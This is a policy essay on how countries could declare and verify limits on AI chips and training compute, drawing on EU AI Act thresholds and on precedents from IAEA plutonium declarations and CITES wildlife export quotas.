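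Existing EU law uses computing thresholds to impose obligations, not to prohibit models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the Commission and assess the dangers.

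Outsiders struggle to count models even at these levels. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI found at least 201 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and another 126 that might be above it. A national ceiling on the number of models above a threshold would be hard to check from public information alone.

### Two ways to count the same run

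The chips-and-time formula is what Erben and colleagues call the hardware-based method. Their other method, which they call parameter-based, works from the model itself:

Training compute (FLOP) = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's individual weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The formula counts only active parameters because some models use only some of their parameters for each token.

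Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the formula gives about 3.8×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for its training. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10<sup>25</sup>, so the formula works well. At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would need about 68 days to perform that many operations. If a developer claimed to have trained such a model on those chips in 20 days, the estimate from chips and time would differ from the formula's by more than a factor of three, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

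For 23 models with enough public information, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and compare their geometric mean with the threshold. If the estimates were 1.0×10<sup>26</sup> and 1.4×10<sup>26</sup>, the official figure would be about 1.18×10<sup>26</sup>. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 1.17×10<sup>26</sup>. The choice matters more when the estimates are far apart. With a tenfold gap, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times, so a developer that understated one figure would gain more from the harmonic mean.

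These methods are too rough to enforce a compute cap to within a few per cent. A run declared at 9×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may well have exceeded a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup>. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, so a regulator could suspect a breach across a wide range of smaller gaps but prove little. A government could reduce the problem by stating a margin of error along with its limit.

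The hardware-based method suits outside checks better, because cloud providers can supply some of the figures and developers guard them less closely than a model's design. However, it can't separate training operations from other work when several jobs share the same chips. The parameter-based method can distinguish the stages of training, and a developer can apply it before the run starts, but it requires details that many companies treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. The Commission's guidelines accept either, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

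### Disputes over what counts as training

Two honest governments could report very different totals for the same model if they count different things. Erben and colleagues would include any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. They would exclude failed experiments, even though these can use a lot of computing power.

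AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10<sup>13</sup> FLOP to generate each move and only about 10<sup>11</sup> to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would therefore miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them.

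Whether to count the computing power one model uses to write training text for another is more contentious. Erben and colleagues would exclude it if other developers could reuse the text. They acknowledge, however, that the preamble to the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that count. The amount to count is also hard to determine because a developer might generate a hundred answers and keep only the best one.

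Distillation causes a similar dispute. Erben and colleagues would count the operations that a "teacher" model performs while the smaller model learns from it, but not the teacher's own training. The Commission's guidelines count the teacher's training as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If a small model took 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to distil from a teacher trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, it would be far below a 10<sup>25</sup> ceiling under Erben and colleagues' rule but far above it under the Commission's.

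Combined models are even harder to count. If a developer builds one large model out of ten that each took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the total could be counted as 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest component for simplicity, but admit that developers could exploit this to hide computation. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, to stop developers from lowering their totals by changing the number format.

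### What erodes a fixed number

Better training methods make any fixed limit more permissive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, if a country keeps a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for three years, a developer at the limit could then build a model that would have taken 2.7×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, the country would have to lower its ceiling to about 3.7×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over the same period. Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was alone worth roughly two years of improvement.

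A fixed ceiling can become tighter for developers at the same time, because the leading training runs double in size about every six months. A limit that constrained nobody when the country declared it could soon rule out the largest runs its developers want, even as the models they can still build become more dangerous. Developers' complaints would therefore be a misleading measure of how much danger the limit prevents.

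A developer could try to avoid monitoring by spreading a run over several sites. Twenty groups of 16 H100s could together complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 90 days if the connections between them were fast enough, although no single group would be large enough to require monitoring under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues address this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a location, have fast connections or work together on the same task. The twenty groups would therefore count as one cluster, but an inspector would still have to discover that they were cooperating. Better methods for distributed training would make such runs more practical.

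Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, often with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such stage for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the compute of its main run. In a study they cite, about 2% extra compute raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68%. About 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went to training after the main run. A country that caps only new models would miss these gains, so the draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit for further training.

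A training cap does not limit the computation used to run a model after it is trained. Some models produce better answers when they work on a question for longer or try several solutions and choose the best, so a smaller model trained within the cap can do some of what previously required a larger one. Caps on installed capacity or total national FLOP do limit this computation, which is a good reason not to rely on a training cap alone.

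### Whether revision can keep a cap useful

In *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are arbitrary, quickly go out of date and are a poor guide to risk, since small models often outperform larger ones. If she is right, a country could stay within its declared limit for years while the limit gradually stopped being a useful check on risk.

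Erben and colleagues accept much of this but reply that regulators can revise a threshold. They suggest reviewing it twice a year, with expert staff following the field between reviews. Another option is to tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then keep pace with the field automatically, but developers would find it harder to plan ahead, and leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

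Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's working paper proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for general-purpose models, which the final guidelines raised to 10<sup>23</sup>. Erben and colleagues want to raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because they expect the current one to cover too many models. Their projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

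Raising a threshold makes sense when it is meant to select the 10 or 20 most advanced models for a regulator with limited staff. But a cap meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach has to fall as methods improve, so raising it would defeat its purpose. A country that declares a limit should therefore state the limit's purpose. Otherwise, other governments can't tell whether a later increase is a routine update or a weakening of the commitment.

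The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately when delay poses a security risk. After 30 days, the change would need approval from an executive council, on which the United States and China would each have a veto. A country can revise its self-declared limit without anyone else's approval, but it could make its revisions more credible by announcing a formula in advance, such as dividing the ceiling by three each year unless it publishes reasons for a different change.

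Revision can't keep every cap working, however. Erben and colleagues concede that compute thresholds would stop working if developers mostly kept their existing large models and improved them with additional training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, though DeepSeek-R1 showed that more of the training could move to the later stages. The alternatives they consider also have problems. Training costs are harder to define than operations, and test scores are available only after training, when a developer may have made its model perform badly on purpose.

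A cap can also fall only so far before it becomes impractical to monitor. A 90-day run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 325 H100s today, but after five years of threefold annual improvements, one or two could produce the same capability. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary offices and eventually homes, and small sites are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as computing power. A country that limits only its computing power can delay these capabilities by lowering its cap, but it probably can't keep them out of reach indefinitely.

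## What a declaration contains and who receives it

A country that has chosen a cap and a unit must declare them in terms that other governments will read the same way. If Maravia, the imaginary country, declared only that it would import no more than 25,000 H100-equivalents next year, nobody could tell whether its army's chips count or which office is responsible for the figure. The sample declaration below, whose entries are all invented, specifies such details.

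| Field | Maravia's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Quantities limited | AI chip imports; training compute per model; transfers abroad of the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Limits and units | 25,000 H100-equivalents (395.6 million TPP); 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; two transfers |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December |
| Baseline | 30,000 H100-equivalents installed; operators plan to import 20,000 more |
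| Covered entities | Everyone who imports chips, trains models or sends weights abroad from Maravian territory, including foreign companies |
| Exemptions | Military systems; shipments below 16 H100-equivalents, up to 500 H100-equivalents a year in total |
| Counting rules | A chip counts when it clears customs, even if it later leaves; further training counts toward the original model's total |
| Responsible authority | Ministry of Industry |
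| Data sources | Customs records, import licences, developers' training notices, a yearly count in data centres |
| Changes during the year | Reductions apply at once; increases wait until the next 1 January |
| If no new declaration arrives | All limits continue for six months, then the import limit falls to zero |

The baseline lets other governments work out the headroom. Without a baseline, a ceiling of 25,000 could be a deep cut or no cut at all. A government could still exaggerate its operators' plans to make a loose limit look strict. The installed stock is harder to inflate because exporters' records may contradict the declared figure.

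Maravia counts every chip that arrives, so a chip that arrives in March and leaves in May still counts toward its ceiling. If it subtracted exports, its total would depend on departures that other countries might not confirm. Retired chips need a rule too, or a country could declare chips retired and keep using them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats broken and surplus chips as working until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction.

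Exemptions do the least harm when they are explicit and have their own limits. The same draft treaty would let its technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Maravia's exemption for small shipments stops at 500 H100-equivalents a year, so small purchases can't add up to a large hidden stock. Its military exemption has no such limit, so the declaration is best read as covering civilian capacity only.

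### Plutonium declarations that nothing compels

Nine countries already file voluntary declarations about another sensitive material, civilian plutonium, which can also be used in weapons. In late 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States sent notes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear activities. The notes, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), set out the policies for managing plutonium that each government "has decided to adopt". The governments asked the agency to circulate the notes and any later statements to its members, but did not ask it to approve or check them.

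According to the Institute for Science and International Security, each country agreed to publish its plutonium holdings every year, with an estimate of the plutonium in its spent civil reactor fuel, and to explain its strategy from time to time. These statements report stocks but don't limit them, so they are a precedent only for the reporting part of a self-declared limit.

Most of the nine have kept filing. The IAEA's list of the statements, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*, shows one from Japan for every year-end from 1996 to 2024. It shows none from the United States for the end of 2019 or 2023, and the US figures for the end of 2017 did not arrive until August 2019. Eight of the nine countries reported for the end of 2024, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), a summary by the International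 Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. Seven reported for the end of 2023.

China is the exception. It declared its first separated civilian plutonium, 13.8 kg, for the end of 2010, as IPFM's *Countries* records, and 40.9 kg for the end of 2016. It sent that last figure in September 2017, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) described the filing as "in keeping with its commitment under the Guidelines". By March 2026, eight annual statements were missing. (SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates the end of Chinese reporting to 2016, which is the year of the last figures, not of the last filing.)

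When China's statement was missing in 2018, the lapse would have been hard to recognise at first because China had filed late before. The agency received China's figures for the end of 2008 in December 2010, together with those for 2009. China's last declared stock was about 0.01% of the 379 tonnes declared for the end of 2024, so leaving it out hardly affects the known total. But the stock was growing when the reports stopped, and a country could likewise stop reporting its AI capacity while that capacity is growing.

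The plutonium statements also show why a declaration has to distinguish ownership from location. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes but holds only 8.6 tonnes at home. A separate Japanese report places 14.08 tonnes in France, which is consistent with the 14.45 tonnes of foreign plutonium that France declares. Germany reports only what is on its own territory, so its declaration leaves out any plutonium it owns abroad. The same problem arises when an American company installs AI chips in Malaysia. If Malaysia counted by location and the United States by ownership, both would count the chips, but if each used the other's method, neither would.

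Only about 146 of the 379 tonnes are under international safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting checks by the IAEA or its European counterpart, Euratom. Readers mostly have to take the declaring country's word for the rest.

### How the IAEA tests a state's declaration

The agency has much stronger powers in countries that have accepted comprehensive safeguards, as countries without nuclear weapons must do when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These countries have to report their nuclear material, and inspectors can check the reports on site.

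The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001), which also uses an invented country, Neptune, describes three reports. An inventory change report lists what arrived and what left, a physical inventory listing shows what was present at a count, and a material balance report reconciles the two. Maravia's records showed 47,000 H100-equivalents at the end of its limit year. If a count in the data centres found 46,000, the ministry would have to explain the missing 1,000. Neptune's forms allow a "concise note" for such explanations.

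A country's nuclear material accounts can balance even if they omit an entire secret facility. Many countries have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, under which they declare much more than their nuclear material. The form from Myanmar's Department of Atomic Energy (DAE Myanmar, 2018) has fields for the capacity of uranium mines, trade in uranium and thorium, and the manufacture of specialised equipment. An AI declaration could similarly list data centres under construction and their power supply. Every 10,000 H100 chips need about 10 megawatts, so a country that declared 30,000 chips would have to explain a new 200-megawatt site.

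Agency analysts then compare the declaration with other information about the state, including inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific publications. They look for contradictions across the country, not just at each site. In its safeguards report for 2019, the IAEA (2020) counted 131 states for which it had developed a tailored approach of this kind. Those states held 97% of the nuclear material under safeguards in countries with comprehensive agreements.

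In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not accept the declaration as complete. Plutonium carries chemical evidence of its history, but AI chips keep no comparably reliable trace of the models they trained. An AI inspectorate could probably copy the IAEA's accounting and its use of outside information, but it would have weaker physical evidence of past activity.

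### Public or confidential entries

Public entries let more people find mistakes. IPFM's experts can compare national plutonium statements only because the IAEA publishes them online, and publication can be slow. The United Kingdom sent its statement for 2023 in September 2024, but the IAEA did not publish it until June 2025, according to IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025).

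A public list of every data centre, with its chips and network connections, would help a spy or a saboteur. A country could instead publish its national limit and yearly total but give site data only to the receiving body. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under the 1991 START I treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

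Another compromise is to declare a range instead of an exact figure. Belgium does this for some categories of its plutonium, which it reports as "not zero, but less than 50 kg". A country could similarly declare between 20,000 and 30,000 H100-equivalents, which would hide the exact figure from rivals. But the range has to be narrow compared with the limit, or it could also hide a breach.

### What silence means

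A system meant to reassure other countries has a serious weakness if a missing declaration means that a country has no limit, because a government can then escape its ceiling by skipping a year's declaration.

Carrying last year's limit forward removes this advantage, at least for a while. IPFM used a similar rule for stocks when the American statement for 2023 did not arrive, temporarily using the 2022 figures instead. This works for one missed year but would make little sense for China after eight missed years.

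A default limit of zero for countries that file no declaration, which CITES applies to sturgeon, gives governments the strongest reason to file, but it works only if someone else enforces it. Chip-exporting countries could refuse shipments to a country that has not filed, but they could not stop its developers from training models on chips already installed. The body that receives declarations could instead set the limit itself, as the International Narcotics Control Board does for countries that do not submit drug estimates, but that takes expertise and an authority over AI that governments may not want to grant.

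Maravia's specimen declaration combines two of these rules. Its training limit continues, because nobody could enforce a limit of zero. Its import limit falls to zero after six months, which gives the ministry time to correct an oversight. Because Maravia wrote the default into its declaration, its trading partners could act on it without first negotiating a treaty.

### Whether a country may raise its limit

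A limit that a government can raise at any time restrains very little. Suppose Maravia has imported 24,000 H100-equivalents by September and its operators want 8,000 more. If the ministry could raise the ceiling to 32,000 that week, the operators would get all their chips. Under the specimen's rule, they can import another 1,000 and must wait until January for the rest.

For a voluntary system, letting governments raise their declared limits after a delay is probably better than allowing only reductions, though the latter would look stricter. If governments could never correct a limit that was too low, they would be encouraged to start with a very high one, and some would refuse to declare at all. A delay keeps each country in control of its limit but gives others some months to object or change their own plans.

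### Whether the receiving body may ask questions

A body that can only publish declarations must publish even obvious errors. It would be more useful if it could also check the arithmetic, ask why a figure was missing, and publish the question with any reply, so that readers could see if none came. With this power, the IAEA could have publicly asked China about its first missing plutonium statement, which would have put China's silence on record from the start.

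The body could ask the country questions about its limit without making it any less self-declared, because the country would still choose the number. If the body could also reject the number, the limit would need the body's consent and would no longer be self-declared.

### Proposed receiving bodies for AI

The IAEA runs both the voluntary plutonium system and mandatory safeguards, so the choice of organisation matters less than the powers countries give it. The table compares two proposals for AI with a body modelled on the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

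| Body | What it would receive | How it could check | What it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Information on how developers and data centres meet shared standards | Remote monitoring, later audits and inspections | Nothing directly, but its findings could cost a country access to chips |
| Coalition Technical Body in the draft treaty | A chip register every 90 days, notice of chip transfers, reports before training runs | Inspectors with access to chips and training data | Training runs and chip transfers |
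| Paris-style register | Each country's own limit and progress reports | Expert review of the reports | Nothing |

Belfield's proposed agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance, and spread access to AI and its benefits. It would examine individual companies and computing clusters. He contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. A certifier could judge whether Maravia has a sound licensing system, but it would need access to data centres to check whether they really hold 30,000 H100-equivalents.

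The agency's powers would grow slowly. It would begin by comparing companies' published promises with regulations and independent findings, then try remote monitoring that does not reveal what a chip is computing, and only later send auditors. Belfield points out that the IAEA had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. He also thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely than a global one. Declarations to such an agency would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

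The draft treaty's Coalition Technical Body would have far more power from the start. Within 120 days, each country would have to register the location, type and quantity of all chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available. Any planned transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Sender and recipient would coordinate with the body on the route and receipt, so it should discover within months that Maravia's record and its supplier's differ by 3,000 chips.

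Before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a country would have to report the expected compute and provide access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the body could pause it later if the model showed worrying abilities. A self-declared limit would matter in this system only if it were stricter than the treaty's. Maravia's planned run of 5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, for instance, would be fifty times the treaty's limit. The body offers the best chance of catching a false declaration, but other countries would have to open their most valuable AI projects to the two leading competitors.

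The Paris Agreement's register of national climate targets is the closest match for a register of self-declared AI limits. Each country chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. The secretariat publishes the targets and experts review progress reports, but nobody can impose a stricter target on a country. Five years is too long for AI, because if training methods kept improving threefold a year, an unchanged ceiling would by then allow the equivalent of 243 times as much compute. Countries would need to submit new AI declarations every year, and to count as more ambitious, each one would have to lower the training ceiling at least as fast as methods improve.

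## Wildlife export quotas: how declared limits work under CITES

In *International wildlife trade quotas are characterized by high compliance and coverage*, Morton, Nijman and Edwards (2024) count more than 25,000 CITES export quotas since 1997. Governments chose most of these limits themselves, so the convention has a long record of how self-declared limits work and where they go wrong.

CITES has about 185 members and regulates trade in more than 40,900 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026). About 97% of these species are in Appendix II, a list of plants and animals that could become threatened with extinction if countries don't control the trade. Exporters need a permit for each shipment of an Appendix II species. A government may issue one only if its scientific advisers conclude that the trade won't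 endanger the species' survival, a conclusion CITES calls a non-detriment finding.

The text of CITES doesn't mention quotas. Countries like them partly because one finding that a whole year's exports won't threaten a species' survival can replace a separate finding for every shipment. A wildlife quota therefore saves the exporting country work, but a declared limit on AI chips would not.

### From the quota to the border

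The current guidelines are in an annex to CITES Resolution Conf. 14.7, *Management of nationally established export quotas*. They define a quota as the maximum number of specimens of a species that a country may export in 12 months, normally a calendar year, and state that it is not a target. The country's scientific advisers should account for legal and illegal hunting when they recommend a quota, and should review their finding every year. The country should send the quota to the CITES Secretariat at least 30 days before the period starts, and the Secretariat should normally publish it within 30 days of receiving it.

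The Secretariat can question a quota but can't reject it. If a quota doesn't fit the available information about the species, or if the country has regularly exceeded earlier quotas, the Secretariat should discuss the problem with the country before publication. If they can't resolve it, the Secretariat publishes the quota with a note of its concerns. CITES's *Explanatory notes for the export quotas* (2025) state that publication does not imply endorsement. A government that thinks another country's quota is too high should raise this with that country directly.

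Suppose a country has a quota of 4,000 lizards and has already authorised the export of 1,000. A trader applies to ship another 250. If the government agrees, it should write "1250/4000" and the year on the permit, so that the importing country can compare the running total, including the new shipment, with the quota. The Secretariat says it will recommend that importing countries reject permits that lack these figures. Some countries also have national laws that let them restrict imports above the exporter's quota.

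This check can miss an exceeded quota because each importing country sees only the permits for its own shipments. For example, three countries could each receive a permit for 150 animals marked "150/200". Each permit would look fine, but together they would cover 450 animals under a quota of 200. The importing countries would discover the excess only by comparing their permits or yearly totals.

A country may also change its quota during the year, and the Secretariat then publishes the new number with the date of the change. A government could therefore raise its limit whenever its exporters reached it. *Implementation and monitoring of nationally established export quotas* (2002), a paper the United States submitted to the CITES conference in Santiago, reported that few countries changed their quotas during the year and that most waited until they declared the next year's quota.

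Unused allowances don't normally carry over. If traders obtain animals in one year but can't ship them until the next, the government may make an exception and count them against the earlier year's quota, but it should not add them to the new year's quota. Like the rest of the guidelines, this is only a recommendation.

### Sturgeon exporters that declared nothing

A country that sets no quota for an Appendix II species can usually still export it, as long as it makes a non-detriment finding for each shipment. CITES adopted a stricter rule for sturgeon. Under a decision described in the 2002 US paper, countries that shared a sturgeon stock had to agree on yearly catch and export quotas. If a country did not report its quota for the following year to the Secretariat by 31 December, CITES treated that quota as zero.

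Thirteen countries submitted quotas for 2002, including Iran, Russia and the United States. The rule did not cover farmed sturgeon or species found in only one country. Countries also had less control over these quotas than over most others, because neighbouring countries had to agree on them.

### Comparing the exporter's and importer's records

The exporting and importing countries are both supposed to include each shipment in their annual reports to CITES, which are due by the end of October the following year. The World Conservation Monitoring Centre (WCMC), a UN body, enters the reports in a public database that grows by about a million records a year. Anyone can use it for a mirror comparison like the one between Maravia's chip records and its supplier's.

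*A guide to using the CITES Trade Database* (Vitale, Pavitt and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with invented figures for lizard skins from Indonesia. The table shows only the skins that Indonesia exported directly, not those it had first imported from Thailand.

| Destination | Importer's figure | Indonesia's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 2 |
| Canada | 6 | 4 |
| Spain | None reported | 1 |
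| Total | 11 | 7 |

Indonesia reported seven skins and the importers reported eleven. Taking the higher figure for each destination gives twelve, which includes the skin that Spain did not report. If Indonesia's quota were ten, it would have met the quota by its own count but exceeded it by the other two. Adding the two columns together would count most of the skins twice.

Exporting and importing countries can honestly report different figures for the same trade. The exporting country may report the permits it issued, but traders often ship fewer animals than their permits allow, or none. Some animals die on the way, and some importing countries don't report Appendix II imports. All three make the exporting country's figure higher than the importing country's. If the importing country's figure is higher, and the exporting country did submit a report, the gap is harder to explain innocently.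 The two countries may still have used different units or species names, or recorded a shipment in different years, for example because the permit was issued in December and the animals arrived in January.

The database contains only trade that governments report as legal. A mirror comparison can reveal a shipment that only one government recorded, but not a smuggled shipment that neither recorded.

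### Disputed breaches in 1999

The 2002 US paper used a WCMC analysis to argue that countries were managing their quotas badly. Twenty-one countries might have exceeded quotas in 1999. The paper's text gives the number of such quotas as 59, but its species table gives 69, including 41 for reptiles. Reported trade in wild ball pythons and emperor scorpions was in some cases more than ten times the quota.

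The United States called an excess serious if trade reached at least 150% of the quota, such as 1,500 animals under a quota of 1,000. It described roughly half of the excesses as serious, but the share appears somewhat lower in its own breakdown, with 26 quotas at or above that level and 39 below it. In three more cases, countries reported exports despite having a zero quota or no quota at all.

The CITES Secretariat replied that the paper might have overstated the harm. The Secretariat had published 639 quotas for 1999, and countries had apparently exceeded 69 of them, or about 11%. It had looked closely at some of these cases and found that most were the result of how trade was recorded, not real breaches. Countries had reported permits instead of shipments, the trade had taken place in a different year from the quota, or the importing and exporting countries had reported it differently.

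A replaced permit can cause such a mistake. Suppose a country has a quota of 1,000 animals and issues permits for all of them. One trader loses a permit for 200 and gets a new one. If the government reports both permits, it appears to have exported 1,200 animals, although no more than 1,000 left the country. The US paper lists several other sources of confusion, such as permit offices that did not coordinate and wild animals exported as pets without being counted against the quota.

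The Secretariat's explanation is convincing for the cases it investigated, but it doesn't show that countries respected the other 570 quotas. Brown and Swails report in *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES)* that only 80 of the 146 members submitted even a partial annual report in 1999. Missing reports can hide breaches, while duplicate permits can make a country appear to have exceeded its quota when it hasn't. The Secretariat also acknowledged that some countries had serious difficulty managing their quotas.

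Both sides agreed that CITES needed more uniform procedures. CITES's *Management of annual export quotas* (2005) records that its members later told a working group to develop guidelines. The members adopted these guidelines as Resolution Conf. 14.7 in 2007.

### How often countries exceed their reptile quotas

In a much larger test, Morton, Nijman and Edwards collected 7,761 reptile quotas that 70 countries had set between 1997 and 2023. To measure compliance, they used only quotas for live animals, which are easier to count than skins or meat. They left out the most recent years because the trade records might be incomplete, and removed overlapping quotas. They then compared the remaining 2,846 quotas with the exports each country reported.

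Countries exceeded 6.6% of the quotas above zero. They also exported animals despite a zero quota in 6 of 134 cases (4.5%). Madagascar had the most breaches, with 82, or about one in seven of its quotas. Ghana exceeded 23% of its quotas and Indonesia 4%.

In the largest breach, Madagascar had a quota of 63 for a species of gecko in 2010 but reported exports of 696. Importers recorded only 318. Madagascar may have reported permits that traders did not fully use, but even the importers' figure was five times the quota. Since Madagascar itself reported exports of eleven times the quota, it was probably not trying to hide the excess, which suggests that nobody was keeping a proper running total.

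The researchers also found 63 quotas for which the exporter's figure was within the quota but the importers' figure was above it. Counting these as breaches would raise the overall rate to between 8% and 9%. The true rate could be higher still, since some importing countries don't report their Appendix II trade.

### Ghana's ball pythons

Ghana's exports of ball pythons, a popular pet snake, are among the clearest of these cases. Morton and colleagues, whose figures cover four consecutive years, say the largest breaches involved captive-bred snakes.

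| Year | Quota | Ghana's figure | Importers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 200 | 130 | 960 |
| 2009 | 200 | 140 | 1,320 |
| 2010 | 200 | 50 | 420 |
| 2011 | 200 | 200 | 770 |
| Total | 800 | 520 | 3,470 |

For 2009, Ghana reported exporting 140 snakes, 60 fewer than its quota of 200 allowed. Importers reported 1,320, which was 1,120 over the quota and more than nine times Ghana's figure.

Late arrivals can't explain a gap this large. Even if every snake that Ghana reported for 2008 and 2009 arrived in 2009, importers should have recorded only 270. Deaths during transport can't explain it either, because they would have lowered the importers' figure. Importers may have recorded some snakes under the wrong source, which would count them against the wrong quota. For example, they may have recorded snakes as captive-bred when Ghana's permits described them as ranched (taken from the wild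 as eggs or young and then reared). Officials in Ghana may also have reported too few exports or issued permits without recording them, or traders may have forged permits.

The figures alone can't show which explanation is right. According to Brown and Swails, when the Secretariat suspects that a country's permits are being abused, it can ask for copies of all the permits the country issued and compare them with those that importing countries received. Checking the permits this way could show whether the extra snakes had genuine ones. A mirror comparison is therefore most useful for deciding which records to examine first.

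### Why compliance need not mean restraint

Countries exceeded fewer than 10% of the reptile quotas, but many of the quotas were easy to stay within. On average, countries exported only 49.8% of the number allowed. Excluding the 717 quotas under which countries reported no trade, the average was 69%. Mozambique set a quota of 10,000 live African forest turtles every year from 1999 to 2008. It reported no exports in that time, and importers recorded only 93 turtles.

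Morton and colleagues also examined trade before and after countries introduced quotas. They needed at least five years of records on each side, which left 69 series, each covering one country's quotas for one species. In 43 of these (62.3%), the country set its quota above the earlier level of trade, as Maravia did with its ceiling on chip imports.

Countries also rarely revised their quotas. Among 624 quota series that lasted at least two years, 240 (38.5%) never changed, and 41 of those had lasted ten years or more. Of the 383 series that lasted at least five years, 62% changed less than once every five years. A quota can stay right for many years if the population is stable, but drought, hunting or forest loss can make an old quota far too high.

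A generous quota can be reasonable. CITES aims to keep trade at a level that a species can survive, and if that level is well above demand, there is no reason to force exports down. A quota that nobody reaches today could also stop a sudden rise in trade later. But the scientific basis for quotas is often weak. Morton and colleagues cite a CITES Secretariat review of 36 non-detriment findings, which found that only 42% fully considered population trends.

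Some quotas appear to have restrained trade. In 10 of the 69 series, exports had been rising before the country set a lower quota and kept it there. In 15 series, exports that had been rising fell and then stayed flat or kept declining. It is hard to know how much of this the quotas caused, because buyers may also have lost interest. The researchers' model compares trade after each quota with a continuation of the earlier trend, not with similar species that had no quota.

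Even a low quota may fail to protect a species because it limits exports, not the number of animals taken from the wild. Hunters can catch several years' worth of animals at once and export them gradually, within each year's limit. Traders can also falsely report wild animals as captive-born, as they do with Indonesian blood pythons once the quota for wild snakes is full.

Exports can be relabelled without breaking the rules, as Indonesia's trade in oriental rat snakes shows. From 2006 to 2023, the country's yearly quota for live rat snakes was between 334 and 500, yet it exported tens of thousands alive. It counted most of them against a separate quota of up to 90,000 for skins or for skins and meat, apparently because buyers intended to slaughter them. Exports stayed within the limits, but the quota for live snakes greatly understated how many were exported alive.

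Many traded animals aren't covered by any quota. About 8.8 million live reptiles were taken from the wild and traded from 1997 to 2021, and probably only about half of them were covered. A country can therefore stay within every quota it declares even if much of its wildlife trade has no quota.

### The ivory quotas of the 1980s

The first CITES quota system to cover one species in many countries was for ivory from African elephants. At a conference in Buenos Aires in 1985, the members agreed that countries with elephants would set yearly export quotas. According to CITES, by June 1987, 14 of the 33 countries with elephants had submitted quotas for 1986, totaling 93,133 tusks, and 17 had submitted quotas for 1987, totaling 97,730.

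Owners of existing ivory also had one chance to have it registered for international trade. Twelve countries registered 118,884 tusks, more than the combined African quotas for either year. One of the twelve was Burundi, which had no elephants. *The Ivory Trade and the Future of the African Elephant*, a summary of a report by the Ivory Trade Review Group, lists Burundi among the four largest exporters between 1979 and 1987 and concludes that most of the four countries' ivory undoubtedly came from their neighbours. The quotas on new exports therefore began alongside a very large stock of registered ivory, some of which had doubtful origins.

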